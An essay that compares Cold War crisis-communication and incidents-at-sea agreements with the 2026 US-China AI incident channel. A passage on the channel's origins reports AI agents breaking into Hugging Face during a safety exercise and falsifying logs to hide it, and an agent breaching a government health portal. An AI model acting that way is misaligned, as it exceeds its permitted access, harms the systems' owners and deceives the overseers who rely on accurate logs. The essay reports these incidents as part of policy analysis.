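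### Cyberspace as an intermediate case

Cyberspace, which armed forces call a domain like the sea or outer space, consists of computers and cables that are each located in some country and owned by somebody. In *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace*, Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021) debate whether it could have rules like those the US and Soviet navies adopted in 1972. Bahney, Reiber and Williams argue that it could not, because cyberspace has no accepted equivalent of the high seas and a hacker is always on someone's network in someone's territory. They add that two hackers inside the same system, unlike two ships that meet at sea, are unlikely to do damage by accident, and that a hacker has no obvious way to make a visible threat like a bomber opening its bomb bay doors near a ship.

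Klimburg, who argues the other side in the same publication, replies that every domain is different and that negotiators should look for what the domains have in common. He goes through the naval agreement article by article. He would refer to effects, such as interfering with a service, rather than define a cyber weapon. He compares aiming guns at a ship to leaving large encrypted files in a foreign power grid, because the files yield no intelligence and look like preparation for an attack. He compares shining a searchlight at a ship's bridge to bombarding a network with scans. The navies also promised not to "embarrass" each other's ships, which in sailors' language means forcing them into risky manoeuvres. Klimburg compares this to spying so heavily on a foreign ministry that it has to disconnect from the internet.

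The comparison works less well for scanning than for the encrypted files. A sailor knows when a searchlight is shining on the bridge, but Klimburg accepts ordinary scanning as part of the internet's background noise, so somebody would have to decide when it became excessive. Several of his rules depend on similar judgments of degree.

Even a physical place may lack the customs that make such rules work. The Space Review's *Reconsidering the efficacy of an “Incidents in Outer Space Agreement”* withdraws its author's proposal, made 13 years earlier, to copy the naval agreement for satellites. He now thinks outer space resembles Antarctica more than the sea, where sailors have had hundreds of years to develop common practices.

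In *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) ask which Cold War practices would still work when nobody can see the forces. In Helsinki in 1975, 35 states from both blocs agreed to give at least 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops near a border, and to exchange observers. Borghard and Lonergan found nothing comparable in the cyber measures drawn up by UN experts or by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. A tank remains just as useful after a foreign officer has looked at it, but a rival who sees a cyber weapon in use can repair the software flaw it depends on.

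Identifying who is behind a cyberattack takes time, especially when governments work through criminals. Russian intelligence officers allegedly worked with hackers to steal data from the American company Yahoo in 2014, and the US Department of Justice did not announce charges until 2017. At sea, by contrast, the crew of a ship that has nearly been rammed can usually tell which country the other ship belongs to from its flag.

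Private companies own and run most network infrastructure, so rules about networks quickly start to regulate domestic business. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, extended those controls to some hacking tools. Security companies objected that they used the same tools to find and fix flaws. The United States never implemented the amendments on systems for detecting vulnerabilities, and the members later relaxed several of the controls.

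Governments can instead limit an agreement by purpose. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but the promise did not cover ordinary spying. American intelligence later reported less Chinese cyber-espionage, but found that most operations against private industry were aimed at defence contractors and at technology firms serving governments and companies. Data stolen from a defence contractor may help an army, a company or both, so Borghard and Lonergan consider the evidence of compliance mixed.

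### Candidate lines for AI

If an AI agreement were limited to physical places, large data centres would be the closest fit. They have fixed locations, and a rival can usually see them from above, though not what their chips are doing. But they stand on national territory and often belong to private companies, so rules about them would immediately affect domestic affairs. The agreement would also need a size limit, and a company could stay under it by building two smaller data centres instead of one large one.

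A training compute threshold marks only a difference in degree. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Schelling noted that bargainers like round numbers, but there are several powers of ten to choose from and no reason to prefer one for its roundness.

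The 150-kiloton limit shows that rivals can agree on a line of degree. But a kiloton measures the explosion itself, whereas a fixed compute limit loosens as training methods improve. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a run at the limit after *t* years can match what would have taken

$$C_{\text{equivalent}} = C_{\text{limit}} \times g^{\,t}$$

when the parties signed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which comes to a *g* of about 2.2. At that rate, a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> would allow after three years what took 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> at the start. The European number would have loosened into the American one without anybody changing the text.

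The rate at which the necessary compute falls is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain came from one design change, which helps large models much more than small ones. For small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, which would loosen the limit by a factor of at most 3.5 in three years. Ho and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated that the necessary compute halved every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That implies a factor of 23 over three years, with a range of 6 to almost 150. Both estimates rely on data that end in 2023.

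The parties could agree to lower the limit as methods improved, but they would first have to agree on the rate of improvement, much as the test ban negotiators had to agree on the number of Soviet earthquakes. A government with a strong AI industry would have an incentive to believe the lower estimates. The Seabed Treaty provided for a conference after five years to take account of new technology. With a *g* of 2.2, a compute limit left unchanged for five years would loosen more than fiftyfold.

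A ban on AI systems acting on another state's networks without permission would set a clear limit, because a network is either in another country or it isn't. But intelligence services enter foreign networks constantly, and Borghard and Lonergan note that states largely accept espionage as lawful. Governments would therefore insist on an exception for spying, and the rule would then depend on how much damage an intrusion did. Victims would also struggle to tell a deliberate attack from an AI system that had escaped its owner's control. Borghard and Lonergan suggest that states commit to keeping offensive cyber operations under military command, with political leaders deciding when to launch them. A similar commitment for AI would at least make a government answerable for what its systems did.

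Nuclear command systems provide a clearer limit within those networks. A 1989 agreement let the American and Soviet armed forces mark out "special caution areas" where they would take extra care. Klimburg suggests applying this idea to the networks that serve only nuclear command and banning all cyber activity there, so that neither side mistakes spying for preparation for a first strike. A rule of "no intrusion" is as simple as "no gas", and it would cover AI systems without anyone having to define AI. It would restrict only what a state does to its rival's systems, so it would not restrict the state's own AI companies. Each side would watch its own networks, so neither would need inspectors.

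The boundary is less clear in practice. The satellites and radars that warn of a nuclear attack may also serve ordinary forces, and Klimburg mentions claims that some states have mixed the two on purpose to protect them. He answers that an area would count only if both sides had agreed on it. But to agree, each government would have to tell the other which of its systems belonged to the area, and that list would be very useful to an attacker. The rule would also leave out biological weapons and most of the ways people might lose control of an AI system.

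## A communication link that limits no weapons: the 1963 Hotline Agreement

A government that finds a foreign intruder in its nuclear command network will want to ask its rival quickly what is going on. A *communication accord* gives it a way to ask. The parties promise to keep a line open, and sometimes to send particular messages over it, but they don't limit any weapons. The Hotline Agreement of 1963 provided only a line. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to notify each other of certain events.

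### Twelve hours for one letter

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter that hinted at a way to end the crisis. A messenger brought it to the American embassy in Moscow in the late afternoon. The embassy had to translate the letter, encrypt it and cable it in sections, and the last section reached Washington nearly twelve hours after the letter arrived at the embassy. The next morning Radio Moscow broadcast a second message, which added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, he again used the radio because it was faster than his diplomats.

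The Soviet embassy in Washington was no better equipped. It handed its coded telegrams to a messenger from Western Union, the commercial telegraph company. Ruhl (2024), whose Lawfare article *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* proposes an AI version of the Cold War agreements, quotes the ambassador recalling that he prayed the young messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl.

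The delays meant that each leader might be answering a position the other had already abandoned, though a faster line would not have settled the dispute over the missiles.

### Taking one item out of the disarmament plans

Proposals for a direct line predated the crisis. Schelling had suggested one, and Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had campaigned for one since 1960. In 1962 both superpowers included better communication between heads of government in their drafts for general and complete disarmament. But the Soviet Union treated its draft as a package, so the two governments would get a direct line only if they also agreed to abolish their armies.

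In a paper given to the disarmament conference in Geneva in December 1962, the United States listed several measures to reduce the risk of accidental war, including advance notice of large military exercises, observation posts and a direct line. It argued that governments could adopt them together or one at a time. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, announced that his government would accept a direct line without waiting for general disarmament. The two sides agreed on none of the other measures, so they kept only the one that nobody opposed. In the test ban talks that summer, by contrast, the negotiators removed the part they could not agree on and kept the rest.

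The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum of understanding, which was an executive agreement under American law, on 20 June 1963. It established a link "for use in time of emergency". Each government had to keep its own end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum did not define an emergency or require either side to send or answer messages. The Americans had advised in their paper against listing the occasions for using the link in advance, though they wanted both sides to save it for crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

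### How the line worked

The hotline carried text rather than speech. An operator typed each message on a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter, and a connected machine in the other capital printed it. The planners preferred text because a leader speaking through an interpreter in a crisis might mishear or answer too hastily. A printed message could also go to several advisers at once. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, so the United States supplied machines with Latin letters for Moscow and the Soviet Union supplied Cyrillic ones for Washington.

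The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Since the cable crossed several other countries, the two governments had to encrypt the messages, but neither wanted to show the other how its own cipher machines worked. They used a commercial machine made in Norway and a method called one-time tape. A teletype represented each character as five pulses that were either on or off, which can be written as ones and zeros. The machine combined each pulse *m* of the message with a random pulse *k* from a punched tape:

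$$c = m \oplus k$$

The operation ⊕ gives 0 if the two digits match and 1 if they differ. If the message is 10110 and the tape reads 01100, the machine sends 11010. The receiver combines 11010 with an identical tape and gets 10110 back. An eavesdropper without the tape learns nothing if the tape is truly random and nobody uses it twice. Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it would send and delivered the copies through its embassy in the other's capital. The two rivals could therefore secure the line without revealing any secrets to each other, which is a large part of why this accord was easier to reach than one with inspectors.

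The line opened on 30 August 1963 with an American test message about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog, a sentence that contains every letter of the English alphabet. Operators then tested the line every hour, with the Americans sending on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, using harmless texts such as passages from literature and encyclopaedias. The tests kept the machines in order and ensured that trained people were always present at both ends.

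### The 1967 war and later uses

The hotline was first put to serious use on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, asked whether President Johnson was there. McNamara, still Secretary of Defense, later recalled that a duty officer phoned him to ask what to do, because the American end of the line was in the Pentagon. Someone still had to arrange for the message to reach the White House, almost four years after the hotline opened.

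Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Johnson told Kosygin that an American carrier was sending aircraft to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an intervention in the war. This is the clearest case of the hotline working as its designers intended. Johnson was explaining a specific fact, and the crews of Soviet ships nearby could see whether the aircraft behaved as he had described.

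Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin wrote over the hotline that unless Israel stopped, the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military". Llewellyn Thompson, who was in the room with Johnson, checked the Russian text to make sure it included the word "military". Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, but he also ordered American warships to move closer to Syria, expecting the Soviet navy to notice. A ceasefire took hold that day. The hotline let each leader know exactly what the other was demanding, though the warships and the pressure on Israel probably did more to end the confrontation.

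Nixon used the line during the war between India and Pakistan in 1971, and Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which continued regardless. Leaders also bypassed it, as in October 1973, when the Soviet ambassador read Henry Kissinger a letter over the phone in which Brezhnev threatened to send troops to Egypt. Ruhl concedes that the value of hotlines is hard to measure, because governments keep most crisis messages secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the line.

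### Upgrades and the duty to notify

The hotline's cable across northern Europe was easy to damage. A Danish bulldozer driver once cut it, and so did a Finnish farmer with his plough. In September 1971 the American and Soviet governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one through an American-led system and one through a Soviet system, which came into service in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, so that a leader could send a map of ship or troop positions instead of describing them in words.

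On the same day as the satellite agreement, 30 September 1971, they signed the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each also promised to notify the other at once of

- any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon;
- unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems.

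Both duties applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement also required each party to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would leave its own territory toward the other party. The parties were to use the hotline for urgent messages.

The duty to announce launches is fairly easy to check, because a government with good radar will see a launch that nobody announced. The other two duties depend on the judgment of the government that has had the accident, which also has the most reason to keep quiet. On 9 November 1979 a training tape made American warning screens show a full-scale Soviet missile attack, and the Air Force sent up fighters before officers identified the mistake. Brezhnev then wrote privately to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American government disputed his account and did not accept the complaint.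 Officials could argue that no real objects had appeared and that they had found the mistake within minutes. But a false alarm of that kind was close to what the agreement was meant to cover, and in 1971 the parties had let each side decide when an event was dangerous enough to report.

### The lines to Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998, and in 2008 they added a telephone link between their defence ministries. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to the phone for many hours. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House,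 said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had tried the hotlines, they had "rung in an empty room".

The best-documented refusal came on 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined for political reasons that better communications equipment would not have changed. Its defence ministry said a few days later that the United States had acted irresponsibly and had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

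The statement shows one reason for China's reluctance. Beijing treats military talks as part of the wider relationship and withdraws them to show displeasure, while American officials want talks most when relations are worst. Another reason is that fear of a collision may keep American forces at a distance, and a reliable hotline would reduce that fear. American ships and aircraft operate close to China far more often than Chinese ones operate close to the United States. Chinese officials have compared crisis tools to a seat belt for a speeding driver, and would rather the driver slowed down. Foreign analysts add that a Chinese officer is unlikely to risk answering a hotline call before the Party leadership has decided what to say.

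The Soviet Union had similar worries about American forces near its borders, but by 1963 it had been through a crisis in which slow messages frightened its own leader. No confrontation with the United States has persuaded China's leaders in the same way. They do sometimes answer American calls, as they did in late 2020, when China was the side that needed reassurance. Chinese commanders feared an American attack, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart. Ruhl writes that Milley reportedly promised to call ahead if the United States was going to attack.

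Military contacts have improved a little this year. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the Washington summit in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communication. A working group met at the Pentagon on 2 and 3 November. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the South China Morning Post, the American side gave no details of any specific agreement. The same article describes contacts over the line restored in November 2023 as limited.

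### The incidents behind the AI channel

An *incident channel* is a direct line through which one government warns another of a serious AI accident or attack. Until 2026, the case for one rested mostly on hypothetical events. In July of that year, nearly 700 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

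No government ordered either intrusion, but the victims could not have known that at first. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing for a week. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

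A different kind of mistake may also have influenced the talks. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), relays a CNN report of 18 September that an American military analyst used a chatbot, which falsely reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were reportedly already in the air to support a boarding when a senior analyst stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the case to the channel. If the story is accurate, a line for reporting runaway agents would be a bad fit for it, because the AI system never left its owner's control but gave a wrong answer that people believed.

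### What the two governments agreed in September

The channel came out of trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries' trade teams had held a first dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Three days earlier, Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the two sides had agreed on an emergency line. The risks he mentioned included runaway agents.

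Trump and Xi endorsed the plan at the summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which are very short and nearly identical. Each government announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing wrote "AI". The Americans expected the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November". Neither text defines an incident or requires either government to report one.

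The agreement's narrow scope made it possible in Washington. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump had written of super intelligence that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", which a phone line lets him do. The talks also left out the most bitter dispute. According to Huxiu, the US trade representative said that controls on chip exports to China were not on the agenda.

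In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he also said the two countries were still setting up the direct channel.

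### Who would call, and about what

Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about what should trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings, and many more of them, than Chan's, which might not prompt a first message until after patients had died.

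According to Huxiu, China and the United States had not settled who decides whether an event threatens national security, and Beijing wanted reciprocity so that Washington could not set the definition alone. The Accidents Measures Agreement let each side judge its own accidents, which avoided that dispute but left a duty that was easy to evade.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. A finance ministry can lead a dialogue, but it isn't an obvious place to receive warnings about malicious code at any hour. Triolo suggests using technical staff in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident involving nuclear command systems should go quickly to the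 two leaders. Together, these proposals imply two levels, with specialists handling most reports and a political line for the worst ones. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar division in 1987, when they created centres for routine nuclear notices and kept the hotline for leaders.

Private developers run most frontier AI, which creates a difficulty that the Cold War agreements did not have. In 1971 the armed forces owned every weapon that either government might need to report. Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic rules that make large developers report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, but a California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Both deadlines are too long for the crises Ruhl imagines,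 in which governments have only minutes.

The recipient must also decide whether to believe the message. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in its power grid and puts the chance of a deliberate attack at *p*. An innocent American government would certainly call to explain, while an attacking one would send the same false reassurance with probability *q*. After a reassuring call, the chance of an attack is

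$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{call}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)}$$

With *p* at 40 percent, a call that every attacker would also make (*q* = 1) leaves the chance at 40 percent, so China learns nothing from it. If only one attacker in ten would make the call, the chance falls to about 6 percent. The caller can make *q* small by including information that an attacker would not want to give away, such as the addresses of the machines involved or a way to shut the agent down. But this information may also reveal how the company's systems work. Triolo expects the channel's survival in bad times to depend on how well the two sides protect it.

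### Compared with the 2024 proposal

Ruhl wanted more than a line. His proposal combines a way to talk with a list of things to talk about.

| | Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Ruhl's proposal, 2024 | Incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events to report | Possible nuclear detonations and unexplained warnings that could lead to war | Civilian and military AI incidents | "Incidents", with no public definition |
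| Advance notice | Missile launches toward the other party | Large training runs; new military systems that use AI | None announced |
| Line | The 1963 hotline | A new line or an existing one | A bilateral channel, no details published |

Advance notice is the most demanding part of Ruhl's proposal. Announcing a missile launch reveals little because the launch is visible anyway, but a large training run is much less visible, and announcing one would show a rival something about a company's plans. Now that Trump has revoked Biden's reporting order, the United States would also have to start collecting the information at home before it could share any.

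Ruhl also warned that China might ignore an AI hotline as it had ignored others. Routine use would partly address this, since an hourly test message keeps an operator at the desk and regular reports of minor incidents would give officials practice at answering before an urgent message arrived. But routine use would not give a government that wants to show its anger a reason to answer.

### Whether the channel works yet

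The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November includes a promise of more cooperation on AI, but Trump and Xi announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Their reported understanding about human control of military decisions is separate from the channel and adds nothing to it.

The two governments had promised a follow-up exchange for November, and Taiwan's United Daily News gave the date as 27 November. In a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri urged them to follow the incident line with talks on what developers must do before they release a system. There appears to be no public report that the exchange took place, and neither government is known to have announced that the incident line is open.

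That is not yet a long delay. The Cold War hotline carried its first test message ten weeks after the signing, and the AI channel was about nine weeks old at the end of November. But the 1963 negotiators had already settled the route, the machines and the delivery of the code tapes in an annex to the June memorandum, while Washington and Beijing have published nothing comparable for the AI channel.

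## Rules of conduct run by the two navies: the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 to prevent collisions between their warships and military aircraft on the high seas, and to keep mock attacks from being mistaken for real ones. The hotline, by contrast, let the two leaders explain an accident after it had happened. The agreement is a code of conduct and limits no weapons. The two governments left its daily running to naval officers, who met every year to review each other's complaints.

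### Close passes and collisions

On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the American aircraft carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea and crashed while attempting another, killing everyone aboard. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, places the crash near the end of almost a decade of dangerous encounters. Ships on both sides deliberately bumped each other, and crews aimed weapons at passing ships and shone searchlights on their bridges. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker*, which was trying to keep them away from a carrier. A carrier has to hold a steady course while its aircraft land, so one ship in its path can stop the landings.

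Until about 1960, most incidents happened in the air. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, cite an estimate that more than 200 American airmen died in them. They argue that these incidents were unlikely to escalate, because only a few aircraft took part and controllers on the ground directed the pilots. At sea, whole fleets might be close together, and a captain far from home might have to decide for himself. The risk grew in the 1960s as the Soviet Union built a navy that could operate anywhere in the world.

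The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union declined. Soviet harassment nevertheless fell sharply late that year and stayed low through 1969. It rose again in 1970 with Okean 70, an exercise involving more than 200 Soviet ships. That November, Moscow unexpectedly accepted the American offer.

Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason, though they say the evidence does not allow a precise weighting. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the talks that naval leaders worried about young officers who lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill for command. Soviet spy ships had also begun to operate off both American coasts, where the US Navy could harass them in return. Relations between the two governments were improving as well, and the Soviet navy could not protect the country's growing merchant fleet everywhere.

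### What the negotiators left out

The talks took only two nine-day sessions, the first in Moscow in October 1971 and the second in Washington the following May. William Smith, in *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to naval staffs who treated the subject as practical and kept it away from political attention.

Politicians still set the limits on what the navies could negotiate. John Warner, the Navy official who led the American delegation, had no authority to discuss encounters between aircraft. The Soviet side agreed to postpone that subject, and the first session produced a provisional text that met every major American aim. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, a staff memo to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, Sonnenfeldt (1971) passed on Warner's warning that Moscow would withhold final approval until it got something on aircraft. Sonnenfeldt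 favoured continuing the talks but wanted to be sure that the American position would protect "our operational and intelligence interests".

The Soviet delegation wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships and aircraft, and the Americans refused. According to Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the US Navy insisted that crews follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions instead. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, regards the Soviet demand as an attempt to win a concession on where American forces could operate. A minimum distance would also have hampered surveillance, since in 1971 a crew often had to get close to see much. Nor does a fixed distance account for the ships' courses, since two ships 500 metres apart are fairly safe on parallel courses but in serious danger on crossing ones.

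Moscow gave way on fixed distances, provided the parties could return to the question, and Russian officials have done so. In 2016 the head of the Russian parliament's defence committee, a former admiral, complained that the agreement specified no distances. Moss now thinks fixed distances may be worth having, because radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure and modern sensors work from further away.

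The negotiators also left out the conduct of submerged submarines, probably for reasons of secrecy. The other rules depend on crews seeing and signalling each other, and a submarine that announced its position would lose its main advantage. Both navies also used submarines to follow each other's ships, and neither wanted to discuss this.

Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, also asked his staff to study whether the result should be an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between governments. It became an agreement between governments. Warner signed it for President Nixon and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov for the Soviet premier on 25 May 1972, during Nixon's visit to Moscow. Herbert Okun, the deputy head of the American delegation, had expected the summit to help, because "leaders want to sign agreements at summits".

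### What the agreement requires

The agreement first tells commanders to observe the letter and spirit of the international collision regulations, the "rules of the road" that settle which of two ships must give way. The word "spirit" matters because a captain could obey the letter of those rules and still harass another ship, for example by steering so that the other ship had to turn. Article III then adds rules for encounters between the two navies. As Pedrozo and the Federation of American Scientists summarise them, ships must

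- stay well clear of each other and avoid hindering the other side's formations;
- keep out of the way of ships that are launching or landing aircraft or taking on supplies at sea;
- avoid manoeuvring in formation through busy shipping lanes;
- watch the other side only from a distance that avoids any risk of collision;
- signal their intentions when they manoeuvre near each other, and warn the other side when submarines are exercising nearby;
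- refrain from simulating attacks, launching objects towards passing ships or shining lights on their bridges.

Article IV requires aircraft commanders to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. Each side must also announce actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, as a rule three to five days in advance.

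The ban on simulated attacks is quite precise. It lists guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes (Raynova 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*), and a sailor can see whether a gun is pointing at him. The phrases "well clear" and "greatest caution" leave much more to judgment, and Ross describes the whole agreement as relying on the self-control of ship commanders.

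A navy with a complaint passes it to the other side's naval attaché, the officer who represents his service at his country's embassy. The two navies then discuss the year's incidents at a meeting that alternates between Washington and Moscow. The parties set up no court or inspectorate.

The first review, held in Washington in May 1973, led to a protocol signed on 22 May. Each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's civilian ships, including merchant and fishing vessels. The protocol set no rules for how those vessels should behave.

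### From the Barents Sea to the conference table

In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent the *Harlan County*, a landing ship, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan a few months earlier, and relations were bad. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* reports that the United States counted six Soviet violations of the agreement between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

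The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. The head of the US Navy considered postponing it, and Defense Department officials had already thought of moving it to a neutral city because of Afghanistan. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that if the Americans stayed away, the Soviets could claim that the United States had breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate it. He also pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations, so violations were a poor reason to skip it.

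Cifrino won, and the American delegation took the *Harlan County* complaints to Moscow on schedule. It refused the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital, which annoyed its hosts. Soviet officers kept reminding the Americans that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

### Why it helped to leave the work to navies

The Soviet officers' remark about Afghanistan shows one advantage of a professional channel. They could separate themselves from a government decision they had not made. The two delegations also shared professional knowledge, such as how much room a destroyer needs to turn and why a carrier cannot swerve while its aircraft are landing, so they could discuss whether a manoeuvre had been dangerous without first settling whose foreign policy was to blame.

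*Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) describes how the first American chairman, Vice Admiral Blackie Weinel, prepared his team in 1973. He wanted "no posturing, no bragging" and no attempts to learn secrets, and he told the team to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right. The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel answered that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast and afterwards told people what an honest man Weinel was.

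Equal standing mattered more to the Soviet side. Captain Edward Melanson, who sat on the American delegation for years, thought the Americans saw the agreement as technical. The Soviet Navy, in his view, valued it for setting the navy apart from the other Soviet services, none of which had such a relationship with an American counterpart. Redden and Saunders add that the connection may have helped the Soviet Navy compete for money at home, which would have given its admirals their own reason to keep the agreement working.

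Both navies kept the reviews quiet. American officers stamped the papers "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY", as Winkler recalls in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promise to punish him. An admiral is much less likely to admit a violation after film of it has been shown on television. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* in the title of his 1985 article.

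The channel was never completely separate from politics. In 1982 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger forbade the American delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow. In 1985 he postponed the review from May to November after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany. But the channel continued in years when Washington had suspended all its other military contacts with Moscow.

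### How many incidents it prevented

The agreement is usually credited with cutting incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo takes these figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, but does not explain who counted the incidents or how serious an encounter had to be to be included.

Even an accurate count would not show that the agreement caused the fall. Harassment had already dropped in late 1968 without any agreement and then returned, so a two-year decline might have been another temporary lull. The Vietnam War had brought the two fleets close together, and American forces left Vietnam in 1973. Relations between Washington and Moscow were also better in those years than in the 1960s.

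John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy under President Reagan, told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Lehman was praising his own service's work, but he linked particular complaints to particular changes, which an annual total cannot do.

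In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and partly credits the agreement. Both navies also had very strong reasons to be careful that month.

### Incidents after 1980

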